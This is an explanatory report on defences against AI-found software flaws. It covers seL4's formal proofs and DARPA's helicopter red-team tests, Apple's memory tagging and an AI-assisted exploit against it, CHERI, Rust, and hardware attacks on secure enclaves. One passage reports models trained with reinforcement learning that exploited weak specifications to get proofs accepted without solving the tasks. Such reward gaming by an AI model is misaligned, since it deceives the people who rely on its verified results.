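The link from the specification to the C code took the most work, because the two describe the kernel's state differently. In the specification, the tasks waiting for the processor form a set, and the kernel may choose any of them. The C code sorts them into queues by priority and searches the queues. The proof defines when a set and a group of queues match. It then shows, for every kernel operation, that if the two match beforehand, the C code makes a choice that the specification allows and the two match again afterwards.

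The proof makes no assumptions about how programs running on the kernel behave. A program may attempt anything the processor permits, so the proof covers both faulty software and software written by an AI attacker.

The team completed the second proof on 29 July 2009, and the work uncovered 160 bugs in the C code. Testing and other checks had found only 16 of them. The proof rules out most of the errors that attackers use against kernels, including overflows and reads beyond the end of a list.

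Sources give different figures for the effort because they count different things. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 8,700 lines of C and says the proof covered 7,500 of them. Heiser says it covered 8,500.

| Part of the original project | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| Proof | 200,000 lines |
| Proving seL4 itself correct | 11 person-years |
| The same, with the tools and libraries the team had to build | About 20 person-years |
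| The whole project, including design and programming | About 25 person-years |

The original proof had roughly 25 lines for each line of C. Heiser argues that seL4 cost no more than other software built to strict security standards, which comes without any guarantee. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines, and programmers cannot change the kernel without updating them. One early change affected less than 5% of the code and took about a person-year to reprove.

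The proofs cover some versions of seL4 better than others. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains them, finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors only in August. The version that limits programs' processor time has had a correctness proof for RISC-V processors since June, but its proof for Arm is unfinished. The proofs extend to the binary only on some types of processor, and they all assume that the kernel runs on a single processor core, whereas most phones and servers have several.

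### The DARPA helicopter test

The best-known test of seL4 was part of HACMS, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. The test used a small quadcopter and then Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

In 2013 DARPA had a red team of professional hackers attack the helicopter's original software. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team broke in within an hour. It could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

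Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software in stages, which the seL4 developers describe in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. They first moved all the software on the mission computer, which handles communication and the camera, into one virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the system into isolated parts. They rewrote the most important parts in a language that prevents memory errors, and left the camera software on ordinary Linux in a virtual machine.

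The red team received the source code, the design documents and the results of the developers' own analysis. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the team spent six weeks trying to get in and failed. DARPA then gave the team full control of the camera's virtual machine, to imitate an attacker who had already exploited a flaw there. The team could not break out of it or disrupt anything else.

In February 2017 the attacks were repeated in flight with people on board. Malicious camera software tried to change the helicopter's route, and an infected USB device tried to spread a virus to the rest of the mission computer. Some subsystems were compromised, but the helicopter flew its course and the safety pilot never touched the controls. In its final report, the red team found no memory corruption or isolation failures in the formally verified components.

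This is strong evidence for isolation, since the attackers knew the design and started from inside the machine. However, the test left out several kinds of attack and relied on some parts that had no proof:

- Radio jamming was out of scope, because software cannot prevent it.
- The helicopter obeyed every command from an authorised user, so an attacker who stole an operator's identity could have flown or crashed it.
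- The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial system without a proof, and relied on the mission computer to shield it.
- The developers had proofs about the kernel and some of the communication code, but only an informal argument that the whole system was secure.

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds that HACMS did not consider commands that look harmless but cause a drone to fail. DARPA's statement that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera partition is therefore too strong for the system as a whole, although it is close to what the kernel proofs support.

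DARPA (2025) wrote that the system had still never been hacked. In a public challenge at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, visitors tried to take over the quadcopter and failed. All of these attackers were people working for a few days or weeks, and the main tests finished years before AI could find serious flaws.

### Assumptions and omissions

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for seL4's guarantees to hold. The main assumptions are below.

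| Assumption | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code are correct | This code enters and leaves the kernel and controls the hardware directly |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | The proof begins only once the kernel is running |
| The processor and memory work as described | Faults or tampering can change data behind the kernel's back |
| Devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory | Some devices can access memory without going through the processor |
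| The model includes every way that information can leak | It leaves out timing, so the confidentiality proof does too |

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) fixes three security flaws, all in parts of the system that the correctness proof does not cover. One could crash the whole system on some 32-bit Arm processors, and another let some privileged programs overwrite a value belonging to a different program. Both affected versions that have a proof, but they were in low-level hardware operations that the proof assumes are correct. The third, which could give an attacker full control of the kernel, affected only a version for Intel and AMD processors that has no proof.

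In March, Heiser had said that the kernel could not crash if the proof's assumptions held. The crash on 32-bit Arm shows how much those assumptions can matter. But nobody has reported a flaw in the code that the proofs cover, and researchers found some of the problems fixed in July while trying to extend the proofs.

Information leaks through timing are harder to stop. When two isolated programs share a processor, one may be able to infer what the other is doing from how quickly its own memory accesses complete. Preventing this requires clearing the processor's internal state whenever it switches between programs, and many processors cannot clear all of it. Researchers at UNSW are still adding this protection to seL4 and trying to prove that it works.

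The proofs also don't cover the software that runs on the kernel. If a banking program has a bug that makes it accept forged signatures, it will still accept them on seL4. The designer could also give a component a capability that it should not have, and seL4 would let the component use it. This is a real danger because a system the size of the helicopter's has tens of thousands of objects and capabilities. The HACMS developers therefore generated the settings for these automatically from a diagram of the components, along with a proof that the settings matched the diagram.

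### The cost of proof, with and without AI

If the proofs work this well, it is natural to ask why so few programs have them. The main answer is cost, which grows faster than the size of the program. In a kernel, almost every operation can affect the others, so a program with twice as much code has about four times as many interactions to check. astrangeattractor turns this into a rough formula, with seL4's 20 person-years for 10,000 lines as the starting point:

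person-years = 20 × (lines ÷ 10,000)² ÷ AI speed-up.

| Lines of code | Without AI | AI makes the work 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (seL4) | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 40 million (Linux) | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |

Under this formula, a hundredfold speed-up lets the same number of people verify a program only ten times as large. No plausible improvement would make it possible to verify all of Linux as it stands.

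The formula is based on a single project, though, and seL4 is unusually hard to verify because its parts depend heavily on one another. Code that divides into independent modules should take much less work. Ten modules of 10,000 lines would take 10 × 20 = 200 person-years, compared with 2,000 for a single block of 100,000 lines. The real saving would be smaller, because splitting a program adds some work at the boundaries. An isolating kernel also makes modules easier to verify separately, because it guarantees that components can affect each other only through their official connections. Most of the components in Heiser's payment terminal have fewer than 500 lines. UNSW expects to finish verifying LionsOS in 2027.

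AI has already cut the cost of some proofs far more than tenfold. If a person-year costs $150,000, the 11 person-years spent on seL4 come to about $220 per verified line. Ho and colleagues' AI agents verified parts of Microsoft's cryptographic library for a few dollars per line. The difference is partly because cryptographic routines are more self-contained than a kernel, and partly because the lower figure excludes the researchers' time.

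Progress has been quick in 2026. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) used a seL4 theorem that human experts had proved in three steps to show why existing language models struggled with such proofs. In July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, 2026) described an AI agent that proved all 4,257 theorems in the core of Iris, a system for reasoning about programs that share memory. The agent also proved 217 theorems about Rust's standard libraries. Most of these theorems already had published human proofs, which the model may have seen in training, so the results probably overstate how well the agent would do on new software.

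Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports an October result in which AI models and human experts proved how an entire Linux program behaves from start to finish. The proof covers the binary itself, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind.

The clearest sign of how large a proof AI can write comes from mathematics. In August, a team of Claude agents took 11 days to write a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose software coordinated the agents, the proof has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines. That is 65 times as many lines as the original seL4 proof, though lines in different proof languages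 are not really comparable. Anthropic reports that people occasionally set priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

The length of a proof is therefore no longer much of an obstacle. But the agents had a human proof from the 1990s to follow, and everybody already agreed on what the theorem said. A software project usually lacks both advantages. A kernel's specification runs to thousands of lines, and somebody has to decide what belongs in it.

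Cheaper proofs will not help much if nobody buys verified products. seL4 runs in some electric cars made by the Chinese company NIO and in national security systems, but Heiser admits that it is hard to use and that experts are scarce. Regulation may increase demand. June Andronick of Proofcraft has added formal verification to the draft operating-system standard for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law that applies in full from December 2027. Under the earlier draft, makers of a verified kernel would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors.

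### Proofs and specifications

The security company Galois, which sells formal verification, argues for a large verification effort in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. Defenders can't win by patching faster, it argues, because attackers need only one good flaw while defenders have to find them all. Galois says AI can now do the hardest part of formal verification and thinks a correctness proof could be "the last patch you need". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has also welcomed AI-assisted verification, because bugs are a major risk for systems that hold other people's money.

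The usual objection to a correctness proof is that it shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may leave out something important. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

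AI makes this problem worse, because a model rewarded for producing accepted proofs may find gaps in the specification. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write programs together with their proofs, rewarding them when an automatic checker accepted the result. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan then found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the tasks. With the weakly specified tasks removed and the training method revised, the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

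The checker can also be wrong. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that made Lean, the proof language Anthropic's agents had used, accept a tiny bogus proof of the same theorem. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and it does not show that the agents' 13-million-line proof is wrong. But people who accept proofs from an AI system without reading them should run them through a second, independent checker. seL4's proofs use a different system, Isabelle, which supports such a second check.

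The objection has less force for seL4 than for most software. Its specification is long, but the security properties that the developers proved about it are short enough for people to review. One of them, that no program changes data without permission, is also what users want from a kernel. Nobody could write an equally short statement of what a web browser or a hospital's booking system should do. For those, it is more realistic to prove a few narrow properties, such as memory safety, and to rely on isolation for the rest.

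Galois's phrase about the last patch is too strong even for seL4, which needed three security fixes 17 years after its first proof. *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27* (Bowne and Spindler, April 2026) discusses a smaller example of the same problem in lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had proved correct. Someone then used Claude to test it with 105 million inputs and found two bugs, both in code the proof did not cover.

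### Frontier AI and seL4

Nobody appears to have published a test of a frontier AI model against seL4. Carlini and colleagues found flaws in every major operating system, but seL4 is not a major one, and none of the systems they named has a correctness proof. The claim that seL4 would withstand an AI attacker therefore rests on the proofs and on tests by human hackers.

The proofs are the better reason for confidence. Provided their assumptions hold, even a more capable model would not find a way to break isolation in the verified C code. It would have a better chance with the applications, drivers, settings and hardware or, within the kernel, the 1,540 or so lines of assembly and start-up code. Defenders can search those lines too, and there are few enough that they could realistically check them all.

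A public test would be affordable, since Anthropic has already searched OpenBSD, a much larger system, quite cheaply. If the attack failed, the testers should also publish how much AI effort went into it, as CIRG asks AI companies to do for cryptographic systems.

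## Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement and other hardware memory protection

seL4's proofs rule out memory errors in a kernel of about 10,000 lines. Phones and laptops have far larger kernels, and nobody has proved one of those correct. In September 2025 Apple introduced a different defence, Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE). The processor checks memory accesses as they happen, and the system stops any program that makes a bad one. The programmer's mistake is still there, but it should be much harder to exploit.

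### Memory errors

Suppose a program stores five daily temperatures in a row in memory, and somebody asks it for the tenth. A memory-safe language blocks the read. A program written in C or C++, the languages used for most operating systems and browsers, normally calculates where a tenth number would be and reads whatever is there, which might be part of a password. If the program writes there instead, it damages other data. Programmers call this a buffer overflow.

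Another common error is use-after-free, in which a program gives back a block of memory but keeps a pointer (a stored memory address) to it. The system then reuses the block, perhaps for a list of people allowed to log in. If the program later writes through the old pointer, it changes that list.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) gives 70% as the industry norm for the share of vulnerabilities caused by memory errors, a figure usually quoted for large C and C++ programs. Memory errors also make up an "overwhelming majority" of the flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety*.

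The flaws AI finds look similar. Of the 95 numbered vulnerabilities Anthropic listed publicly on 2 November 2026, 65 (68%) are labelled as access outside permitted memory or use of memory already released. The sample is skewed, however, because Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly since software tools can confirm them almost perfectly.

### How Apple's tags work

MIE gives each protected block of memory a tag, a small secret number. The processor keeps the tag with the memory, and the program's pointer to the block carries a copy. Whenever the program uses the pointer, the processor compares the two tags. If they differ, it blocks the access, and the operating system can end the program.

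In the temperature example, the five numbers might have tag 7 and the next block tag 12. The request for the tenth number carries tag 7, but the memory it reaches has tag 12, so the request fails. The allocator, the software that hands out memory, gives neighbouring blocks different tags, so an overflow into the next block is always caught. The allocator also changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, so old pointers to that block stop working.

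Arm, whose processor designs Apple builds on, published the original tagging system in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes several weaknesses that made the system unsuitable as a defence. One of the system's modes reported a mismatch only after a delay, which left attackers a short time to act. The system also did not check accesses to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables, so an overflow could reach that memory undetected. Apple worked with Arm on a stronger version, released in 2022, and always uses the mode that stops a bad access immediately.

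Tag checks slow a processor down, so Apple uses them only where software cannot protect memory on its own. Its allocators sort memory into groups by the type of data it holds, which makes it hard for an attacker to make a program misread one type as another. The allocators can separate types only in units of 16 kilobytes, so tags protect the smaller blocks inside each group. The sorting also works on older iPhones, which lack the hardware for tags.

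MIE covers the kernel and more than 70 other system processes on the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. App developers can turn it on for their own software. Apple particularly wants messaging and social apps to have it, because attackers can use them to reach a specific person. Google had offered memory tagging on Android a year earlier, but only to users who joined a programme for people at high risk.

### The odds of guessing a tag

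Arm's tags are four bits long, so there are only 2^4 = 16 possible values. Sometimes a flaw lets an attacker reach a distant block whose tag they do not know. They then have a 1 in 16 chance of guessing it, or 6.25%. An exploit may need several such accesses, and if each one requires a new guess, the odds fall quickly:

| Correct guesses needed in a row | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 16 |
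| 2 | 1 in 256 |
| 3 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 4 | 1 in 65,536 |

Tags work despite these odds because a wrong guess crashes the program. The attacker loses their progress, and the allocator chooses new tags when the program restarts, so the attacker cannot rule out the value that failed. The crash also leaves a record. An encryption key with the same odds would be useless, since a computer can try 65,536 keys in far less than a second.

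Suppose a spyware company attacks 100 phones with an exploit that needs one lucky guess. It can expect about six successes and 94 crashes. Any of the crash reports might lead Apple to the flaw, and Apple says such spyware costs millions of dollars to develop. A criminal with a cheap exploit and no need for secrecy might accept the same odds.

The protection is weaker for a program that restarts automatically while nobody watches for crashes. With one guess per attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

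1 − (15/16)^n,

which passes 50% at the 11th attempt and 95% at the 47th. An AI attacker can repeat an attempt 47 times as easily as once, so anyone running a server with memory tagging should treat repeated crashes as a possible attack.

An attacker may be able to avoid guessing the tag, for example by learning it through a side channel. To save time, modern processors start on instructions before they know whether they will need them, and the work they discard can still affect timing. Apple cites research showing that Google's Pixel phones leaked tags this way.

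Apple says it designed its chips so that memory tags cannot influence speculative execution, the work a processor does early in case it is needed. It also limited Spectre variant 1, a related and long-standing leak that it says no consumer operating system had solved. Apple estimates that an attacker would now typically need to find at least 25 such leaks to have a more than 95% chance of success.

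An attacker can also look for a flaw that never causes a mismatch. For example, a program might store a user's name and whether they are an administrator in the same block. Both have the same tag, so an overlong name could overwrite the administrator setting without causing a mismatch. Apple acknowledges that MIE does not stop overflows within a block, but describes them as extremely rare.

### Apple's tests and the M5 exploit

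Apple's own attack team tried to break MIE from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype hardware. The team took exploit chains, in which each exploit opens the way for the next, from earlier real attacks and tried to make them work against MIE. MIE blocked all six chains for which Apple published results, and the team could not restore any of them by replacing the flaws that no longer worked with new ones. The team also tried recent flaws that seemed most likely to survive MIE, but the few memory errors that remained were too unreliable to exploit.

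These results are good evidence that Memory Integrity Enforcement works against the kind of spyware that existed before 2025. However, Apple was testing its own product, and it finished the tests before anyone had a model like Mythos Preview.

Calif, a small security company, ran a test with Mythos Preview in spring 2026. One of its researchers found two macOS flaws on 25 April, and by 1 May the team had a working exploit for a Mac with Apple's M5 chip and the kernel's MIE protection turned on. As far as Calif knows, it was the first public exploit of this kind against the macOS kernel on hardware with MIE. The exploit started from an ordinary user account on the machine and gained full administrative control.

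The attacker must therefore already be able to run programs on the Mac. A remote attacker would first need to exploit another flaw or trick the user into installing something. Calif also tested a Mac rather than an iPhone, where apps run under tighter restrictions.

According to Calif, Mythos Preview found the flaws quickly because they were of known types, and it helped throughout the exploit's development, but getting past a new protection took human expertise. Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, said that the model was good at reproducing documented techniques but had not yet shown that it could invent entirely new ones (iClarified, 2026). Stronger models have come out since May, so this limit may no longer apply.

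Calif handed Apple a printed report in person in May. Apple said it was reviewing the findings, according to MacRumors' *Apple Alerted to macOS Security Vulnerability Uncovered With AI Tool* (2026). Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* confirmed in July that macOS 26.6 included the fixes. Apple therefore took roughly two months to fix flaws that the team had exploited in six days. Calif had reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple since March.

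Apple had predicted that MIE would make exploits "significantly more expensive" to develop, but Calif's exploit took a few people six days, which seems inexpensive. It is not directly comparable to spyware that costs millions, because those chains usually have to break into a phone from outside, and Calif's exploit covers only the last part of such an attack. Calif has also not said how many other flaws it would have had to discard because MIE made them useless. Calif says that MIE was never meant to be "hacker-proof", and that some of the growing number of AI-found flaws will inevitably get past it.

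In Carlini and colleagues' terms, MIE is partly a hard barrier and partly friction. It reliably blocks the simplest overflows, however long an attacker persists. But it does not fix the program's flaws, so an attacker who can examine many of them with little effort has a better chance of finding one that the tags do not catch.

### CHERI

CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the US research institute SRI International, replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities instead of relying on secret tags. Each capability contains an address, the bounds of the memory it may reach, and permissions such as reading or writing. These capabilities resemble seL4's, but the processor checks them on every memory access.

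A CHERI pointer to the five temperatures records where the row begins and ends. A request for a tenth temperature always fails, with no 1 in 16 chance of getting through and no secret for the attacker to learn. A hidden bit marks each genuine pointer. If a program tries to alter a pointer to reach more memory, the processor clears the bit and the pointer stops working.

Bounds alone do not prevent use-after-free errors, because an old pointer still has valid bounds after the program frees the memory. The system has to find and cancel old pointers before it reuses the block. An overlong name can also overwrite the administrator note beside it, unless the compiler gives each field of the record its own bounds.

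The changes CHERI requires have held it back more than these gaps have. Pointers double from 64 to 128 bits on a modern computer, and developers have to recompile their software and sometimes change it. Arm has built a research prototype called Morello, but CHERI has not reached ordinary phones and laptops. Attackers have therefore had much less reason to work on it than on Apple's protection.

### Rust and Android's figures

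Tagging and CHERI make it safer to run code that contains memory errors, while a memory-safe language keeps most of these errors out of the code. Rust is the main choice for operating systems because it gives programmers nearly as much control over the machine as C++ does. Its compiler rejects programs that might use memory after freeing it, and adds checks that catch attempts to access data past the end of an array. Rust needs no special processor, so it also protects older devices.

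Google is writing a growing share of Android's new code in Rust, and in 2025 its own developers added slightly more Rust than C++. Vander Stoep reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities that year for the first time. In 2019 their share was above the industry figure of 70%.

Google had by then about five million lines of Rust in Android and had found one potential memory vulnerability in them, which it fixed before release. The comparison with older code is striking:

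| | Memory vulnerabilities per million lines |
|---|---|
| Android's C and C++, historically | About 1,000 |
| Android's Rust | 0.2 |

That is a 5,000-fold difference, which Google more cautiously describes as over 1,000-fold. The Rust rate is uncertain because it is based on a single flaw, and people have had less time to find flaws in the newer code. But even if the Rust code contained four more flaws, its rate would be one per million lines, a thousandth of the older figure.

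Rust does not guarantee memory safety everywhere either. Code that controls hardware or works with C libraries sometimes has to handle raw memory addresses, and programmers mark these parts as "unsafe". The compiler still makes many of its checks there, but it cannot guarantee that the addresses are valid. About 4% of Android's Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, is unsafe. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would be expected to contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities, but Google has found only one.

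That vulnerability was a buffer overflow in a library that reads images. Even very safe code benefits from a second layer of protection. In this case, Android's standard allocator would have made the flaw impossible to exploit, because it places inaccessible regions next to large blocks of memory, so the overflow would have crashed the program.

Rust has also made Google's developers faster. Their Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than their C++ changes, and they rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. The comparison covers changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, though the two languages may have been used for different kinds of work. If the result holds elsewhere, it removes a common objection to safer software, that it slows developers down.

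Existing code is a harder problem than new code. Google concentrates on new code, where it has found that preventing memory errors brings the quickest gains, and leaves most older C++ in place. AI makes this riskier. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old memory error in FFmpeg, a widely used video library that had long been tested with random files. That flaw would probably have been difficult to exploit, but other old ones will not be. A company that cannot rewrite everything could start with the old code that reads files and messages from strangers. Google has done this in Chromium, the basis of its Chrome browser, by replacing the code that reads web fonts and some image files.

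The three approaches differ mainly in how certain they are and how much people have to change:

| | Memory tagging | CHERI | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow into the next block | Always caught | Always caught | Caught outside unsafe code |
| Access to a distant block | Caught 15 times in 16 if the tag is unknown | Always caught | Caught outside unsafe code |
| Use after free | Caught unless the tags happen to match | Needs an extra mechanism | Prevented outside unsafe code |
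| What has to change | Processor and operating system | Processor, with software recompiled | The program itself |

Rust and hardware protection also work together. Rust prevents most memory errors in new code, and memory tagging or CHERI can protect old C++ and catch mistakes in unsafe Rust.

### A flaw in a memory-safe virtual machine monitor

The flaw that Mythos Preview found in a virtual machine monitor was in unsafe code of this kind. The monitor keeps cloud customers separate from one another, a similar job to Xen's in Qubes OS. Each customer controls everything inside their own virtual machine, and the provider has to assume that some customers are hostile.

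A virtual machine monitor has to imitate devices such as disks and network cards and pass data between a customer's memory and its own, so the programmers could not avoid unsafe code. A malicious customer could use the flaw to make the monitor write outside the permitted part of its own memory, on the provider's side of the boundary.

Carlini and colleagues say it would be easy to crash the monitor this way. They think the flaw might also form part of a larger attack, though the model did not manage one.

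They did not name the program in April, but it was probably Firecracker, Amazon's open-source virtual machine monitor, written in Rust. GCVE (2026) records a Firecracker flaw with the same effect, published the same day and credited to Anthropic. To exploit it, a customer needed administrator rights inside their own virtual machine, which cloud customers normally have. Running code on the provider's computer also required unusual conditions, such as a customised kernel.

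AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says none of its services were affected. The flaw was in an optional feature that is off by default, and Amazon has released fixed versions. The damage was therefore small, but a worse flaw in the same place might expose other customers' data.

Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* argues that patching this flaw leaves in place the code that imitates devices, and that AI models will keep searching that code for flaws. Edera sells a competing product, but the point is sound. Unsafe code is at least easy to locate, because programmers must label it in Rust. A defender can aim an AI search, extra human review or a proof at those lines first.

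### Logic errors, stolen credentials and old devices

As several of OpenSSL's flaws showed, memory protection does not prevent logic errors, in which a program uses memory correctly but does the wrong thing. Such errors used to be much harder to find automatically, because random testing mostly detects crashes. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can identify what a program is meant to do and find where it behaves differently.

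Anthropic's public list includes a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptographic library, that let attackers forge certificates for any website. Another flaw, in the workplace chat program Rocket.Chat, let attackers bypass the login and gain administrator rights. Rocket.Chat's developers write mostly in TypeScript, which is already memory-safe.

As memory errors become rarer and harder to exploit, attackers will probably turn to logic errors more often. The falling share of memory errors in Android is good news only because the number of dangerous flaws is falling too. If attackers moved to equally useful logic errors, that share would fall without users becoming much safer.

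Stolen passwords get an attacker past memory protection just as they do past a correctness proof.

No software update can add tag-checking hardware to an older iPhone, so its owner needs a newer phone to get full MIE. People who keep an iPhone for six years may not have it until the early 2030s. In September 2026 Apple patched a memory flaw that attackers may have used in sophisticated attacks on specific people, but it did not extend the fix to older iPhones and iPads until 26 October, according to The Hacker News' *Apple Backports Fix for Exploited CoreGraphics Flaw to Older iPhones and iPads* (2026). For about a month, owners of those devices had neither the patch nor the hardware protection, while attackers could study the September update to find out what it had fixed.

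## Secure enclaves and the memory-bus attacks of 2025

Tag checks and memory-safe languages make it harder for an attacker to take over a computer. Secure enclaves are meant to protect data on a computer that somebody else already controls. When a hospital rents a cloud server, for example, the provider's administrators can normally read everything in the server's memory, and so can anyone who breaks into the provider's systems.

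### Encrypted memory and attestation

Companies routinely encrypt data in storage and in transit, but a program has to decrypt the data before working on it. An enclave protects the data while the program is using it. The processor encrypts everything the enclave writes to the memory chips, using a key that never leaves the processor, and blocks other software from accessing the enclave's memory. It also signs an attestation, a statement identifying the software that the enclave started with.

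Intel's SGX protects selected parts of a program in this way. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so customers can usually move existing software into one without rewriting it. According to *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware), Intel will eventually drop SGX in favour of TDX. Nvidia offers similar protection for the graphics processors that run AI models.

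The Linux kernel document *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* describes the attacker as a "potentially misbehaving host", meaning the provider's own software on the server, including the virtual machine monitor. Once an intruder has taken over an honest provider's host, it is as dangerous as a dishonest provider's host.

### A request to a confidential server

If the hospital analyses patient records on a rented server with an AMD processor, it has to trust something at almost every step. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how such a server works and whom its users rely on.

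1. The hospital packages its analysis program as a virtual machine and calculates the hash it should have. It trusts its own software, because an attacker who can reach a bug in the program over the network can still exploit it.
2. The provider starts the virtual machine. A small separate processor on the AMD chip creates a random encryption key for it and hashes its starting contents. The hospital trusts AMD's hardware and the firmware on that small processor.
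3. The hospital asks for an attestation. The small processor signs the hash with a key derived from a secret that AMD fixed in the chip during manufacture. The hospital checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the two hashes. It trusts AMD to guard its master keys and certify only genuine chips.
4. The hospital opens an encrypted connection and sends the records. It trusts that the connection ends in the virtual machine that produced the attestation.
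5. The program decrypts and analyses the records. If the provider's software tampers with the encrypted memory, the hardware detects it. The hospital trusts the provider to keep people with special equipment away from the running server, and hopes that side channels reveal little.
6. The program returns the result. The hospital has no guarantee of getting one, because the provider can stop the virtual machine at any time.

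The fourth step is weaker than it looks. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection. In all seven, an attacker could divert the connection so that the user checked a genuine server but encrypted the data for a compromised one. The problem affects Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp.

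The third step depends entirely on the manufacturer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that no technical safeguard stops a manufacturer from helping a spy agency to produce valid attestations for a fake enclave. The agency could then add the fake enclave to a network, perhaps without anyone noticing, though it would not necessarily be able to read an enclave that is already running.

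Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, uses attestation similarly. The phone encrypts a request only for servers that attest to running software Apple has published for outside researchers to inspect. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so its customers place nearly all their trust in one company. The hospital divides its trust between AMD and the cloud provider, but a serious failure by either could still expose the records.

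### Three attacks with cheap equipment

In autumn 2025 two groups of researchers published three attacks on server enclaves. All three require someone to open the server and fit an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Published | Cost of equipment | Protections broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 30 September | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
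| WireTap | 30 September | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | 28 October | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, indirectly, Nvidia's attestation |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which KU Leuven says can access protected memory without leaving a trace. The university says attackers might reach the hardware through data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance programmes. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, which extracted SGX's attestation key, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

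Intel could initially point out that the first two attacks worked only on its older servers with DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to WireTap by the same team, extended the work to newer servers with DDR5. It extracted an attestation key from a fully patched Intel machine. On AMD's newest server processors, it extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential virtual machine, despite OpenSSL's constant-time code.

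Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than 1% of that, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They also needed control of the server's operating system, which a dishonest provider already has.

Much of the weakness comes from how server enclaves encrypt memory. With the same key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory cannot read the data directly but can recognise when a value repeats at that address.

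Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers did not have this problem. When Intel moved enclaves to servers, it gave up some of the protection to encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel has told the researchers that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

Narrower fixes have not lasted long. In 2024 an earlier attack by the Battering RAM team broke AMD's protection with about $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. AMD and Intel responded with software fixes, which Battering RAM then bypassed. DDR5 memory makes the Battering RAM method impractical, but in September 2026 *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented another cheap device that works on DDR5. The device can make a protected server treat old data as current, and on TDX it can also lead to forged attestations. It takes minutes to install and,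 unlike earlier DDR5 devices, does not slow the memory down, so it is harder to notice.

### A leaked attestation key

Stealing an attestation key is more dangerous than reading one server's memory, because the key lets the attacker sign false statements about other computers. The hospital might receive a valid signature, conclude that it is talking to an enclave and send its records to an ordinary machine whose owner can read them. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a stolen key lets any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

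They tested this on four blockchain networks, including Secret Network, which uses enclaves to keep transaction contents private. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they extracted a key in under 45 minutes, joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation and received the secret value that protects the network's data.

TEE.fail extended the problem to AI systems. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own, without breaking Nvidia's processor. In one demonstration, a chat interface for a language model passed the attestation check while running with no enclave protection, so a user who typed confidential information into it would have had no warning.

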